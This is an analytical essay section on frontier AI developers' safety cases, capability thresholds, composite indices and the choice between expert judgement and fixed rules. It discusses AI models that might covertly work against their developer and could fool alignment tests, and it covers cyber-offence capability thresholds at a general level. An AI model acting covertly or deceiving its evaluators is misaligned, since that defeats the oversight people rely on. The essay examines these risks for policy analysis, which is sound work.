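Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses an inability argument as one part of a larger case about AI systems that might secretly work against the company. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have a strong ability to act without anyone noticing. Other claims are that hidden bad intentions are unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. If these claims were independent, one could fail while the others still protected the company.

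Anthropic's claims aren't independent. The claim about hidden intentions rests partly on alignment tests, and a model with strong covert abilities could fool those tests. Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert abilities than earlier models. According to Mowshowitz, this weakened the first claim and some of the supporting claims, although Anthropic thought its conclusion had more support than it needed. He worries that describing each model as a change from the last report will tempt the company to dismiss every small change.

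The inability argument is now much weaker in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach Critical. In another announcement, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High.

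Like the High threshold, the Critical threshold can be met in either of two ways. A model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Because either is enough, the two options help to explain why 15 unsolved challenges did not keep GPT-6.2 Astra below the Critical threshold.

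Anthropic still makes an inability argument about its own higher cyber tier. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model must be able to conduct operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". The model must meet all of these conditions, so a weakness in any one keeps it below the tier. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the tier, although it scored near the top of one exploit-writing benchmark and solved 341 of 869 tasks (39%) on another, which includes some impossible tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed different models, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between their verdicts comes from OpenAI joining its conditions with "or" and Anthropic using "and", though it could be a large part.

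Developers can therefore no longer claim that their strongest models are too weak at hacking to be dangerous, particularly after the results on AISI's ranges. Narrower claims may still hold, such as that a model can't reliably defeat an alert security team, but developers now rely mainly on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model: Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and Mythos, which goes only to approved organisations. A sound argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities would cover both versions, whereas an argument based on safeguards has to succeed separately for each and fails for both if someone steals the model.

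### Composite indices

None of these four developers' policies averages scores across the steps of a threat. Their assessments do include composite numbers, some of which are useful for other purposes.

Anthropic's main combined score is the AECI, its version of a general capability index from the research organisation Epoch. According to Mowshowitz, a rise of five points roughly doubles the chance of success at a given task. That can only be true of tasks a model usually fails, since a 60% chance can't double. The index is an average, which suits the AI research threshold quite well because that threshold depends on how fast overall capability is rising.

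The index is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is for a particular threat. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, slightly above Fable 5's 161. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, judged that it could not string exploits together as well as Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, partly because Anthropic had deliberately avoided training it on cyber tasks. Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. Ranking the models' danger by the index would have put Opus 5 first for both threats.

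The biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 also had a composite score. A team of experts on bacterial viruses wrote the top-rated report, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If a plan has to be feasible to do harm, high scores for its other qualities can't make up for a low feasibility score. The composite is suitable for picking the best report, but the feasibility score is the one to compare with the threshold.

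### Judgement or rules fixed in advance

Anthropic's policy requires a "strong argument" for safety and fixes no tests in advance. The company dropped pre-specified tests in October 2024, before the flexible third version of the policy in February 2026. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also said that a requirement to test every three months had pushed staff into running frequent evaluations when they could have been improving them.

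The DNA-screening test shows why judgement can be safer than a fixed rule. Mythos 5.1 passed the two virology tests but fell far short on DNA screening, a test that Anthropic no longer trusts. If a rule had required notably good results on all three automated biology tests before concluding that a model can help with known weapons, Mythos 5.1 would have been cleared. Anthropic instead treated the model as having the ability. Rules written in advance also depend on a correct account of the threat, and the disagreement over tacit knowledge suggests that nobody can be sure of having one for biology.

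The drawback of judgement is that outsiders can't check it. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the old rules and reported that one round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, and one set wasn't designed to show the safety margin the policy required. These failings were small, but the company could identify them because the rules were specific. It would probably be much harder to list the ways in which an argument wasn't strong enough.

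Developers can also revise flexible thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026 and its AI research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July revision, steady overall progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". That reason is fair, but when a company rewrites a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the company has clarified the threshold or loosened it.

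Other developers face the same complaint. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April 2026 version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's new reports are largely self-reported, though it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't keep.

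At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. Full outside review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the conclusion. The company's oversight trust can also ask for a review. The company's own judgment on its hardest threshold therefore helps determine whether outside review is compulsory.

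A fixed threshold would not have solved this by itself. The ratio of 1.97 and the estimate of 1.88 were both below 2, and both disputes are over what to do when the margin of error includes the threshold. A developer could settle that before testing by stating whether the best estimate or the upper confidence limit has to be below the threshold. It could also publish its diagram of the threat and name the steps it expects to be limiting. Experts would still decide whether a test had worked properly, as they did with DNA screening.

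It would be reasonable to let experts treat a model as more dangerous than the rule implies on their own authority, but to require an outside reviewer's agreement before they treat it as less dangerous. The likely downside of treating it as more dangerous is some unnecessary safeguards, and the developer bears much of that burden. Treating it as less dangerous puts the public at risk, and the people deciding work for a company that wants to release the model.
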